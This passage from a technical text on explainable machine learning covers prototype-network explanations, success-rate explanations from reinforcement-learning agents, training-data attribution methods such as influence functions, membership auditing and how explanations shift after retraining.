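where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the two match exactly. In one example, a region of the picture scored 3.954 against the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, while the best match for the head of a Brewer's sparrow scored only 1.447.

During training, a prototype starts as a list of numbers that need not match any picture. A later step, called projection, replaces these with the representation of the most similar region in a training image of the same species, so the network can show the user where the numbers came from. Chen and colleagues contrast ProtoPNet with post-hoc methods because its explanations are "actually used during classification". That is true of steps 2 to 4, but step 1 is as opaque as in any other image network.

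### Explanations that leave prototypes out

ProtoPNet adds up the scores of all its prototypes but shows the user only the highest few. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters with an invented network that has five prototypes for two kinds of penguin.

| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Score, first picture | Score, second picture |
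|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal's beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

The first picture gets 47 points for emperor and 115 for royal, so the network classifies it as a royal penguin. If only the top prototype is shown, the explanation is that the bird has a royal penguin's beak. The second picture has the same top prototype with the same score of 8, so it gets the same explanation, but the network classifies it as an emperor penguin because it gets 137 points for emperor and 115 for royal.

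Soria and colleagues then calculated how many prototypes an explanation must list before their scores guarantee the prediction. The average was more than ten on six of seven image collections, including about 25 for cars and 239 for birds. For the seventh, a collection of handwritten digits, it was 8.8. Wrong predictions needed longer lists than correct ones, averaging 352 prototypes compared with 217 for birds.

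They conclude that nearly all the original explanations for these networks are misleading. But their standard is strict, because it lets every unlisted prototype take any score up to the lowest listed one, even in combinations that no real picture would produce. A shorter list might therefore be adequate for the pictures the network is given, though it would not be a proof. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends the method to prototype networks with other similarity measures.

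### What the network matches and what people see

Even a complete list of prototypes helps only if people and the network find the same things similar. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments on this with ProtoPNets trained on bird images.

In the first, they changed a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice, so that a prototype would match a different part of the bird. In their examples, the network still classified the species correctly but matched a prototypical head to the bird's stomach. They tried this on 200 pictures, counting a success if they could move any of the five best-matching prototypes, and succeeded with 99.5 per cent of the pictures for one network and 93 per cent for another. Training the networks to resist such changes lowered these rates to 34 and 27 per cent, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary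 pictures from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent.

In the second experiment, which needed no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues saved the training pictures of half the species as heavily compressed JPEG files, as might happen when data comes from several sources. The networks were right on 80 to 82 per cent of test pictures compressed in the same way, but on only 45 to 50 per cent of the uncompressed originals. They had learned to use traces of compression, which people barely notice, as evidence of the species, yet the explanations still showed heads and wings. Compressing training pictures at random, regardless of species, brought accuracy on both versions to between 74 and 78 per cent and made the similarity scores steadier, but didn't completely solve the problem.

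In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the prototypes in ProtoViT, a newer bird classifier, with parts of car photographs. After further adjustment, accuracy fell only from 87.2 to 85.7 per cent in their best network, but from 84.5 to 77.8 per cent in the smallest of the three they tested. One network recognised a seabird, the least auklet, mainly because its eye resembled a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

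The headlight explanation is faithful in the narrow sense that that score contributed most to the output, but it is useless to anyone who wants to know how the network recognises an auklet. The prototypes serve as reference points in the network's representation, and it seems that many different points will work if the final weights are adjusted to suit them. Baniecki and Biecek's result shows that a network's accuracy is poor evidence that its prototypes mean what they seem to mean. It doesn't show that ordinary bird prototypes are meaningless, because Baniecki and Biecek chose the cars deliberately.

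### Tests with people

*HIVE* (2021) describes studies with 50 participants each. People who saw ProtoPNet's explanations believed 73.2 per cent of its correct predictions, but also 53.6 per cent of its wrong ones. When they had to pick the correct prediction out of four by comparing the explanations, they were right 54.5 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. With ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, they were right only 33.8 per cent of the time. ProtoTree's similarity scores had a correlation of 0.06 with people's own ratings.

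*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes how *HIVE* framed its questions and proposes a different test with people. But a survey of the field, *This looks like what?* (2025), still describes the gap between the two kinds of similarity as unresolved.

More recent designs have tried to make each prototype stand for one recognisable thing. In *Tell me why* (2025), on average, 86 per cent of the image parts a prototype responded to belonged to a single category. For *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people judged whether sets of image parts showed one concept, and rated its prototypes significantly more consistent than those of two other methods. This is progress, but a consistent prototype can still depend on something other than what it appears to show. In the JPEG experiment, a prototype could have matched only heads and still have depended on the compression.

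*ProtoSSL* (2026) argues that researchers have to measure separately for each model whether people find a prototype similar to the input. In its study, seven final-year medical students judged prototypes for heart recordings without knowing which of two models had produced them. The results suggest that a model with better predictions doesn't necessarily have prototypes that people prefer. The study used only cases that both models had classified correctly, so it doesn't show whether the prototypes would help a doctor catch a model's mistake.

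An experiment with a simulated racing car provides better evidence on that. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared 25 people who saw prototypes of the driving program's past situations with 25 who saw no explanation. The prototypes helped people anticipate the program's failures without raising their overall confidence. This meets the last section's standard for a good explanation, although two groups of 25 are small.

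### Counting an agent's past successes

The driving program uses *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Many such agents give each action a *Q-value*, an estimate of the future reward it will lead to. A Q-value of −0.181 means nothing to most people, so Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues want a robot to report how likely an action is to succeed (*Explainable robotic systems*, 2020).

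One of their methods works this out from an *episodic memory*, a record of what the agent did in each attempt at its task (an episode). For every pair of a situation and an action, the agent keeps a count of tries and a count of successes:

1. At the start of an episode, begin an empty list.
2. Whenever the agent takes an action, add the situation and the action to the list, and add 1 to that pair's count of tries.
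3. If the episode ends at the goal, go through the list and add 1 to the count of successes for each entry. If it ends in failure, leave those counts alone.
4. Divide each pair's successes by its tries to get its probability of success.

Cruz and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that had to find its way through several rooms to a table without leaving the floor. After 50 episodes, the probabilities of success from the first room were 48.09 per cent for going left, 70.46 for going right and 64.24 for staying put. The robot could then say that it went right because this gave it the best chance of finishing the task.

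The sentence is easy to understand, but it gives the wrong reason for the robot's choice. The robot chooses by its Q-values, not by the counts. It also picks actions partly at random, favouring those with higher Q-values, so it will sometimes go left even when left has the lowest probability of success. The ratio is a justification of the action, in the sense used earlier, and the memory is separate from the part of the system that decides.

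The method also gives every action in a successful episode the same credit. Staying put scored 64.24 per cent because the robot often reached the table afterwards, although standing still hardly helped it get there. *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues, 2022) makes the ratio more specific by splitting a task into parts. Its simulated spaceship must escape some black holes, collect a shield and reach a wormhole, and each part has its own probabilities of success. The agent's explanations can then cover how an action serves the current part as well as the whole task.

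### When the environment changes

Suppose the robot has gone right from a room 40 times and reached its goal 30 times. Its probability of success is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. Then someone blocks the corridor, and only two of the next ten tries succeed. The probability calculated from all 50 tries is now 32 ÷ 50 = 0.64, although the recent rate is 2 ÷ 10 = 0.20. A user who hears "64 per cent" will be badly misled about the next try.

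One repair is a *window*, which counts only the latest tries. A window of ten gives 0.20 here, but it ignores the 40 earlier tries, and ten tries are few enough for luck to matter. If the true rate were still 0.75, a window of ten would show 0.5 or less about 8 per cent of the time. A window also has to be set up in advance, because the published algorithm starts a new list for each episode and keeps only the totals, which aren't enough to recover the last ten results later.

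The other repair is *decay*, which makes old tries count for less and less. Cruz and colleagues have a second method that does something close to this, although they introduced it to save memory. It keeps one running estimate for each action and adjusts it after every try. For an action that ends the episode, and with the learning rate of 0.3 that they used, the adjustment is

new estimate = old estimate + 0.3 × (outcome − old estimate)

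where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the estimate starts at 0.75 and the two successes come on the third and eighth of the ten tries, it ends at 0.19, close to the recent rate. But if they come on the first two tries it ends at 0.05, and if they come on the last two it ends at 0.53. Decay gives up precision in order to react quickly, and a smaller learning rate would make the estimate steadier but slower to notice the blocked corridor.

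Both repairs help someone who wants to know what will happen next. An auditor who asks about the robot's 41st try, however, needs the old figure of 0.75, because that was the robot's record when it acted. It is safest to store every outcome with its date and calculate whichever figure is needed.

### A memory that helps choose the action

Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, describe an agent whose memory does affect what it does. A network estimates how good each situation is, and a small memory holds situations that the network judges badly, each with its own estimate. The agent finds the memory closest to its present situation and combines the two estimates:

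value = w × (memory's estimate) + (1 − w) × (network's estimate)

The weight w is close to 1 when the situation matches the memory and shrinks as the distance between them grows. Suppose w = e^(−distance), the memory's estimate is −1 and the network's is 0.4. At a distance of 0.5, w is 0.61 and the value is −0.45, so a situation the network rated as promising becomes one to avoid. At a distance of 2, w is 0.14 and the value is 0.21, so the network's estimate outweighs the memory's.

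To produce an explanation, Blakeman and Mareschal run the trained agent through the task once and list the closest memory at each step, along with its weight and the action taken. They keep only the highest-weighted entry for each memory, then drop every entry with a weight of 0.5 or less. In a simple maze, this left a short sequence of moves that included the essential turns.

This explanation is more informative than a list of retrieved cases because the weight shows how far the agent relied on each memory. But it leaves out a memory with a weight of 0.45 even if that memory changed the decision, and it may include one with a weight of 0.9 even though the network alone would have led to the same action. The memories are also not exact records of events, because the learning rule gradually shifts each one towards the situations the agent meets. In versions of the agent that learn a separate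 rule for choosing actions, the combined value only helps to train that rule, so the memories affect the choice only indirectly.

### Adding, editing and deleting cases

A change to the case store affects a nearest-neighbour predictor immediately, without retraining. If the lender discovers that Case A repaid, two of our applicant's three nearest neighbours are now repayers and the program approves her. If the lender deletes Case A instead, Case E takes its place among the nearest three. E defaulted, so the program still refuses her, which shows that a case can count toward a decision without being necessary to it. The lender would have to delete both A and B for Case D to enter the nearest three and the program to approve her.

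Adding cases works the same way. A and B would outvote one new borrower who had repaid and was almost identical to the applicant, but two such borrowers would get her approved. Each change also affects every later applicant who has that case among the nearest three, and no one else. An auditor therefore needs the case store as it stood on the day of the decision, because the store is as much a part of the program as the distance rule.

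In a prototype network, deleting a prototype removes its score from every later sum. Without the royal beak, the first penguin above would get 47 points for emperor and 35 for royal, so the network would change its answer. Deleting the training photograph does not remove the score, because the network has kept the prototype's numbers.

People can use prototypes to correct a network. For *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), researchers trained a ProtoPNet on bird pictures with misleading patches added. They judged 27 of its 1,509 prototypes to be clearly focused on the patches and expected users to remove those prototypes. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users split a prototype that seems to mix two concepts by sorting its image parts into two groups. The 54 participants in its study also judged whether the new prototypes were more consistent. People make these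 edits based on what they can see, so they would probably miss a prototype that shows a head but responds to compression.

Blakeman and Mareschal copied memories from a trained agent to new agents. Whenever a new agent's situation was close enough to one of these memories, it took the stored action and adopted the stored value. This made the new agents learn faster, but an agent given a bad memory would follow it too.

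Deleting a case may not remove all of its influence. If the lender's program measures distance with a network trained on Case A, then A helped determine which borrowers count as similar. Removing A from the store takes away its vote but doesn't change the network's parameters.

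## Tracing an output back to the training data

To measure what a model learned from Case A, the lender can retrain it without that loan, keeping everything else the same, and see how much the applicant's score changes. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, treat this retraining as the ideal that practical methods of training data attribution approximate. They measure its effect by the change in the model's loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The lender can't compute a loss for the refused applicant, whose outcome is unknown, but they note that one can compare the models' outputs instead.

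### Resemblance and contribution

The five stored loans show how much a loan's contribution to a decision can differ from its resemblance to the applicant's case. Suppose a lender trains a linear formula on them, using income, debt ratio and a constant, and codes a default as 1 and a repayment as −1. This is the formula used earlier to weight past cases. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 0, so it refuses our applicant, who scores 0.404. The last column shows her score after retraining without that row's loan.

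| Loan removed | Distance from applicant | What happened | Her result after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.224 | defaulted | 0.184 |
| B | 0.412 | defaulted | 0.306 |
| C | 0.608 | repaid | 0.514 |
| E | 0.632 | defaulted | 0.779 |
| D | 0.900 | repaid | 0.731 |

The two loans farthest from her, D and E, change her result more than A, the nearest, does. No single loan was necessary for the refusal, since every result is still above 0.

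The result for E is odd because its borrower defaulted, yet removing the loan makes the case for refusing the applicant much stronger. The formula fitted to all five loans gives E a value of 1.51, well above the recorded 1, so including E in the training data lowers the formula's output for both E and the applicant. In the earlier sum over past cases, E had the largest weight in favour of refusal. The two methods differ because that sum divides up the output of one fitted formula, while retraining produces a different formula.

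In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) found that for a test picture of a handwritten 7, many of the training pictures that increased the model's error were also 7s. An auditor who looked only for similar pictures with the same label would have counted them as supporting the prediction.

### The influence function

Retraining once for every example is too slow for most models. Koh and Liang therefore borrowed an approximation from statistics, the *influence function*, which works from the finished model. It can be derived in four steps:

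1. Training chooses the parameters that make the total loss as small as possible. At that point the gradients of all the examples add up to zero.
2. Remove one example, z. Its gradient, g_z, drops out of the sum, so the remaining gradients add up to −g_z.
3. The parameters now have to move until the sum is zero again. The second derivatives of the total loss, collected in a matrix H called the *Hessian*, describe how fast the sum changes as the parameters move. A move of Δ changes it by about HΔ.
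4. Setting HΔ equal to g_z gives the move: Δ = H⁻¹g_z.

Multiplying by the gradient of the test input, g_test, turns the move into a change in the model's error on that input:

change in test loss if z is removed ≈ g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_z

(Koh and Liang's own version has a minus sign, because they start by giving z slightly more weight, and a factor of 1/n, because they average the loss over n examples.)

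A positive result means that the example helped. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) describes this in terms of the model's own prediction. The model would be less confident in that prediction without an example that has a positive score, and more confident without one that has a negative score. Loan E would have a negative score for the refusal.

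The formula differs from a search for similar cases in two ways. Examples that the model fits badly have larger gradients, so outliers can have a lot of influence. The Hessian also accounts for the rest of the training data, so an example has more influence if it shifts the parameters in a direction that barely changes the loss on the other examples.

For a model with a million parameters, H would have a trillion entries, so Koh and Liang never write it out. They use a standard technique for multiplying H by a list of numbers to compute H⁻¹g_test once, then combine the result with the gradient of each training example.

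The derivation assumes that the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that training reached that point. Neural networks usually satisfy neither condition. The derivation also assumes a single training run on one set of data, which is false of a model updated in successive rounds.

### A worked example

Take the line y = θx and fit it by least squares to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6). The best slope is

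θ = (1 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 3 × 6) ÷ (1² + 2² + 3²) = 23 ÷ 14 = 1.643

The estimate of the slope without the third point uses half the squared error as the loss. At x = 3 the line predicts 4.929, which is 1.071 too low, so the point's gradient is −3 × 1.071 = −3.214. H is the sum of the squared x values, 14. The estimated change in slope is −3.214 ÷ 14 = −0.230, which gives a slope of 1.413.

Retraining on the other two points gives 5 ÷ 5 = 1.000. The influence function's estimate of the change is in the right direction but only about a third of the right size.

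The error comes from step 3, which uses the curvature of the full data even though the third point is gone. That point supplied 9 of the 14 units of curvature, so only 5 remain, and the same push moves the line by 3.214 ÷ 5 = 0.643. The share of curvature that a point supplies is its *leverage*, h, which here is 9/14. Dividing the estimated move by 1 − h corrects the error.

| Point removed | Leverage | Influence estimate | Corrected estimate | Retrained slope |
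|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.071 | 1.689 | 1.692 | 1.692 |
| (2, 2) | 0.286 | 1.827 | 1.900 | 1.900 |
| (3, 6) | 0.643 | 1.413 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The correction is exact here because squared error has the same curvature everywhere. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) proposed it for more complicated models and tested it with logistic regression on images, emails and sound recordings. They removed between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training data and retrained the model. The ordinary influence function typically underestimated the resulting change, while the corrected version came close to it.

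The ordinary version does well when there are far more examples than parameters, because no single example then has much leverage. This probably explains why Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched retraining for logistic regression on 55,000 digits. The ordinary version does worst on the unusual examples an auditor is most likely to be looking for. When Rubinstein and Hopkins planted mislabelled pictures, such as a car labelled as a truck, it tended to underestimate their effect.

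### Correcting an example, and removing several

Suppose the 6 in the third point was a typing mistake for 3. The lender may then want to know what the model would have done with the correct figure, which differs from what it would have done without the point. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguish removing an example, changing its weight and replacing the mixture of data, and warn that an estimate for one does not apply to another.

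Koh and Liang's formula for correcting a data point uses the difference between the old gradient and the new one. For the third point this is −3.214 − 5.786 = −9, so the slope changes by −9 ÷ 14 = −0.643, to 1.000. Retraining on the corrected data also gives 1.000. The influence function is exact this time because changing y does not change the curvature.

The effect of removing several examples at once is harder to estimate. People usually add up the individual scores, but Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that this approximation can be inaccurate for a whole group. Even exact individual effects do not sum to the group's effect. Removing the first point raises the slope by 0.049 and removing the second raises it by 0.257, a total of 0.307 before rounding, but removing both raises it by 0.357.

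Duplicates make the problem worse. If the training data contains (3, 6) twice, the slope is 1.783. Removing one copy lowers it by 0.140, but removing both lowers it by 0.783, nearly three times the sum of the separate effects. So if a bad loan record appears twice in the lender's data, each copy may look fairly harmless on its own. Basu and colleagues add a second-order term to account for such interactions. Tailor and colleagues instead score a whole subset by how much less certain the output would be without it.

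### The main families of methods

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) reviews the methods developed since Koh and Liang's paper. Many are versions of the influence function that need less computation. EK-FAC, for example, approximates the Hessian one layer at a time.

A second family follows the training run. When training takes a step on an example, it moves the parameters against that example's gradient, which changes the test loss by roughly

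−(step size) × (g_z · g_test)

TracIn adds up these products across checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saved during training. If an example's gradient pointed in the same direction as the test input's at most checkpoints, training on that example repeatedly lowered the test loss. TracIn resembles comparing gradients to find similar cases, but it covers all of training instead of only the end.

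*Datamodels* scores training examples without using gradients. The researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data and records each model's output on the test input. The researcher then fits a linear formula that predicts the output based on which examples the subset included, and each example's coefficient is its score. This measures the effect of retraining fairly directly, but few organisations could afford it for a large model.

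TRAK shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix, which can reduce millions of numbers to a few thousand while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. The influence calculation then needs only a small matrix.

Researchers often compare these methods by the *linear datamodeling score*. They draw random subsets of the training data and predict the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of its examples. They then train a model on each subset and measure how well the predictions correlate with the actual outputs, usually by rank.

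In the least-squares example, the three subsets of two points have predicted slopes of 1.413, 1.689 and 1.827, and retraining gives slopes of 1.000, 1.692 and 1.900. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1, even though the first prediction is off by 0.413. A high rank correlation is therefore good evidence about which examples mattered more than others, but weak evidence about how much any of them mattered.

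### Random variation between training runs

Least squares gives the same line every time it is run on the same data, but a neural network usually starts from random parameters and sees its examples in a random order, so training it twice on identical data produces two different models.

Suppose the applicant's score typically varies by 0.2 between such runs, and that removing Case A lowers the average score by 0.02. The lender would need about 800 runs with Case A and 800 without it before the difference was twice its standard error. Even then, the result would describe the average effect of Case A under the lender's training procedure, not its effect on the particular model that refused the applicant. Using the same random seed with and without Case A doesn't fully remove the random variation, because removing one example can shift the others into different batches and change how training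 proceeds.

Nautiyal (2026) encountered this limit in *Traceprop*. On a small language model trained from scratch, the best methods had linear datamodeling scores of about 0.64, compared with 0.001 for random scores. On a 160-million-parameter model pretrained on general text and then fine-tuned to classify film reviews, no method scored much above 0.07. The noise ceiling, an estimate of the best score that run-to-run variation would allow, was only 0.167, with an uncertainty of 0.321.

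Nautiyal's explanation is that a pretrained model already has most of the features it needs and barely depends on any one fine-tuning example. If that is right, a better tracing method wouldn't help, because there may be no single fine-tuning example that caused a given output.

### Tracing invented facts in language models

Yu and colleagues avoided some of this difficulty by using facts that a model could have learned from only one place. They fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on documents about invented facts. Some documents taught new functions that always return the same value, and the others taught arbitrary rules for sorting objects into queues. They asked a question about one fact, in wording that no training document used, and checked whether each attribution method ranked the documents that taught the fact above the rest. They scored each method by recall, which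 is the share of those documents it found when it returned as many documents as had taught the fact.

This design let them change one feature of the data at a time. When they raised the number of documents per function from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents written in the style of the question brought TRAK's recall almost to zero. On the sorting rules, none of the gradient-based methods exceeded 0.32. BM25, a search formula that matches words without using the model, did well throughout.

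They trace the failures to two causes. A document's score averages over all its tokens, although only a few state the fact. The usual loss makes this worse, because a token's gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. Once the model has learned a fact so well that p is 0.99, the tokens that state it keep only a hundredth of their weight.

Yu and colleagues removed that factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test, a simple product of gradients had a recall of 0.01. Counting only the top tokens raised it to 0.30, removing the factor raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the two changes together added between 35 and 72 percentage points on average.

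Recall measures where a fact came from rather than what would happen without a given document. When 50 documents contain the same fact, deleting one would probably change nothing. Yu and colleagues therefore ran a retraining test on a separate set of real facts. They deleted the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model eight times and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. When they deleted the most documents, removing the factor increased the fall from 8 to 40 per cent for TRAK, and both changes together increased it from 30 to 46 per cent for EK-FAC. Counting only the top tokens made little difference here, and in a real audit nobody would know in advance how many tokens to count.

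Matlin and colleagues describe an example that also suggests whole documents are often too coarse a unit. Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the training documents behind a small model's toxic output. Dropping the highest-scoring 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. The scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues then separated these and penalised about 2 per cent of the tokens during training, which reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

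### Provenance, effect and stability

*From Behavior to Provenance* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things an auditor might want from an attribution score: that it picks out the kind of training data one would expect to matter, that it picks out data whose removal changes the model, and that it gives the same ranking when someone repeats the calculation.

Researchers trained a small model for tabular data on 5,000 artificial prediction tasks. A program had generated the tasks, so they knew how each one was made and whether it contained a "shortcut", a misleading clue to the answer. They ranked the tasks by several methods, deleted some, and retrained from scratch with the same number of training steps. They measured performance on 22 real datasets by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

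Deleting the 5 per cent of tasks with the highest influence scores lowered performance by 0.013, compared with 0.002 for a random 5 per cent. Deleting the lowest-ranked 5 per cent raised it by 0.003. The comparison between methods looked like this:

| Method | Extra fall from deleting the top 10% instead of a random 10% | Share of shortcut tasks in the top 5%, relative to all tasks | Extra fall when deleting only shortcut tasks | Agreement between repeated rankings |
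|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.008 | 1.60 | 0.030 | 0.85 |
| TracIn | 0.002 | 1.81 | 0.023 | 0.80 |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 1.10 | 0.008 | 0.78 |
| Similar representations | −0.005 | 1.00 | −0.002 | 0.70 |

The second and third columns come from a test of how the model handled shortcuts. TracIn was best at finding tasks that contained shortcuts, but the influence function was better at finding the ones that mattered. An auditor who judged the methods by how relevant their top examples looked would have chosen TracIn.

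Choosing tasks by how similar their representations were did worse than choosing at random, even though the method's rankings agreed fairly well from one calculation to the next. A stable ranking can therefore be wrong about which tasks contributed.

These are small effects in a small model. Random deletion at 5 per cent varied by 0.004 across only four runs, so the gaps of 0.001 and 0.002 for TRAK and TracIn may be noise. The tests also measured average performance, which can hide changes in individual outputs.

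### Naming a source instead of an example

An auditor may care less about which loan record influenced a refusal than about which file it came from, such as a credit bureau's report or the lender's own payment history. Nautiyal, who built the Traceprop tool, also tested whether it could identify the source. Traceprop takes the training rows with the most influence on an output, adds up the size of their scores for each source and corrects for how common each source is. It then multiplies each source's total by how strongly the test input's gradient involves that source's columns. The baseline uses only this gradient measure and ignores the training rows.

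The figures below are a measure of how often the top-ranked source was correct, averaged over 20 runs.

| Data | Traceprop | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.630 | 0.466 |
| Home Credit (loan defaults) | 0.567 | 0.524 |
| Lending Club (loans) | 0.670 | 0.619 |
| Bank Marketing (sales calls) | 0.481 | 0.503 |

The COMPAS row concerns models trained on the data that ProPublica analysed, not the proprietary tool itself. Tracing influence clearly helped on that data and helped a little on the two loan datasets. On Bank Marketing it did slightly worse than the baseline, though the difference was not significant after correcting for testing four datasets. Nautiyal points out that Bank Marketing was a single table divided into "sources" afterwards, while the other three combined data that came from different places.

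Even in the best case, the verdict was wrong about a third of the time, which is too often to settle a dispute about one refusal. The method also ignores the signs of the scores when adding them up, so a source that pushed towards approval counts as much as one that pushed towards refusal.

### What an outside auditor needs

Retraining requires the complete training data, the training code and settings, and a great deal of computing. Influence functions avoid retraining but still require the training examples and the parameters of the model version that made the decision. TracIn also requires checkpoints saved during training. The computing is not trivial even for small models, and Yu and colleagues' main comparison took about 2,400 hours on high-end graphics chips.

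If a lender records compressed gradients while training a model, an auditor can later use them to trace a new decision back to the training data without another pass over that data. Traceprop, which records gradients this way, added 2.6 per cent to the time needed to fine-tune a model with a billion parameters and 11.3 per cent for one with 6.9 billion. This only works if the lender turned on the recording before training.

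An auditor who can see only the model's outputs can't calculate any of these scores. The lender could calculate them but could also manipulate them. The auditor may do better to choose a group of examples and ask the lender to retrain the model without them, under supervision and with several random seeds.

### Testing whether a document was in the training data

An auditor without access to the training data may still be able to find out whether a particular document was in it. This is a weaker finding than showing that the document contributed to the output. The point (1, 1) was in the training data for the line above, but removing it changed the slope by only 0.049.

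The usual clue is that a language model tends to give higher probabilities to text it was trained on. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, turn this into a test:

1. Split the document into passages and obtain the probability that the model gives each token.
2. Combine several measures of how well the model predicts each passage into one score. A small set of documents whose status is already known determines how much each measure counts.
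3. Compare each passage with passages known not to have been in the training data, which gives it a p-value.
4. Combine the p-values in a way that lets a few striking passages stand out. A p-value of 0.01 adds about 32 to the total, 0.5 adds nothing and 0.9 subtracts about 3. The document's score is the average.
5. Compare this score with the scores of other documents known to be absent.

If the auditor has 99 documents that were not in the training data and one of them scores at least as high as the suspect document, the suspect document's p-value is (1 + 1) ÷ (99 + 1) = 0.02.

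The auditor needs token probabilities for text they choose, which not every provider supplies, but doesn't need the model's parameters. To test for fine-tuning data, the auditor also needs access to the model as it was before fine-tuning.

The results depend on how heavily the model was trained on the documents. The test found 15.6 per cent of the scientific papers used to pretrain a model with 6.9 billion parameters, at a setting that wrongly flags 1 per cent of papers that were not used. It found 53.45 per cent of the medical questions and answers that were used twice in fine-tuning a smaller model.

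Detecting that a model was trained on a collection of papers is easier than identifying which of the papers were used. When half the papers in a collection had been in the training data, a test of the whole collection detected their use for about 75 per cent of collections of 30 papers and for all collections of 100. But when Niu and colleagues tried to list the individual papers, with at most 10 per cent of the list expected to be wrong, the list contained fewer than a tenth of the papers that the model had been trained on. A publisher could therefore learn that a developer had probably used its journals without being able to name many of the articles.

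All of this depends on a fair comparison group. The test for a whole collection responds to any difference between the suspected documents and the absent ones, including topic or date. In one setting with the medical records, false accusations rose above the 10 per cent limit when the comparison group had a larger share of long answers, even though the model and the suspected documents were the same.

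## Explaining an old decision after the model has been updated

If an auditor no longer has version 1 and uses version 2 to explain why the loan applicant was refused, the explanation will be wrong. Although both versions refuse her, they give different weights to the information in her application.

Suppose the auditor looks for similar cases and multiplies each difference between borrowers by the size of the model's weight for that feature. Version 1 weighs income and debt equally, so its distances are the ordinary Euclidean ones. Version 2 makes each difference in debt count 1.2 times. Case C differs from the applicant by 0.1 in income and 0.6 in debt, so under version 2 its distance from her is

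√[0.1² + (1.2 × 0.6)²] = 0.727

| Case | What happened | Distance, version 1 | Distance, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | defaulted | 0.224 | 0.233 |
| B | defaulted | 0.412 | 0.418 |
| C | repaid | 0.608 | 0.727 |
| E | defaulted | 0.632 | 0.646 |
| D | repaid | 0.900 | 0.900 |

Under version 1 her three nearest cases are A, B and C, and C repaid. Under version 2, E takes C's place, so all three defaulted and the refusal looks unanimous when it was not. (The weighting rule matters as well as the version. The sensitivity weights described earlier pick A, B and E even for version 1, so the auditor has to record which rule the search used.)

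A counterfactual explanation goes wrong in the same way. Version 2 requires an income of £42,000, so an auditor who used it would tell her she had missed approval by £12,000, when she had missed it by £5,000.

### How much explanations change after retraining

Operators retrain models because the world changes. Sometimes only the inputs change, such as when a lender starts to attract poorer applicants. In other cases, the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes, which is called *concept drift*. For example, a debt ratio of 40 per cent might become riskier when interest rates rise.

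Even a slight change in the training data can alter explanations a lot. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks on data about loan applicants, then added a little random noise to the data and trained again. For each test case, they checked whether the three features that an explanation method ranked as most important were still the top three after retraining, and whether they still pushed the output in the same directions. They ran a similar test on countries' life expectancy using a real change in the data, training the second network on data from 2012 onwards as well.

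| Explanation method | Same top three, loan data | Same top three, life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the output | 7% | 18% |
| LIME | 18% | 27% |
| Kernel SHAP | 19% | 13% |
| SmoothGrad | 90% | 91% |

SHAP divides a model's output among its input features. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input. The test is strict, because a case fails if even one of the top three features changes. On the loan data, the first three methods kept between 51 and 64 per cent of their top features on average. Still, an applicant who asked for her three main reasons would usually get a different list after retraining, even though the networks were about equally accurate.

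SmoothGrad's steadiness doesn't show that it is more faithful, because a measure that ignores the model, such as Euclidean distance on the raw inputs, would be perfectly steady.

Meyer and colleagues also derived a limit on how far retraining can move a model's parameters, under simplified assumptions:

change in parameters ≤ √(L × d ÷ γ) + C

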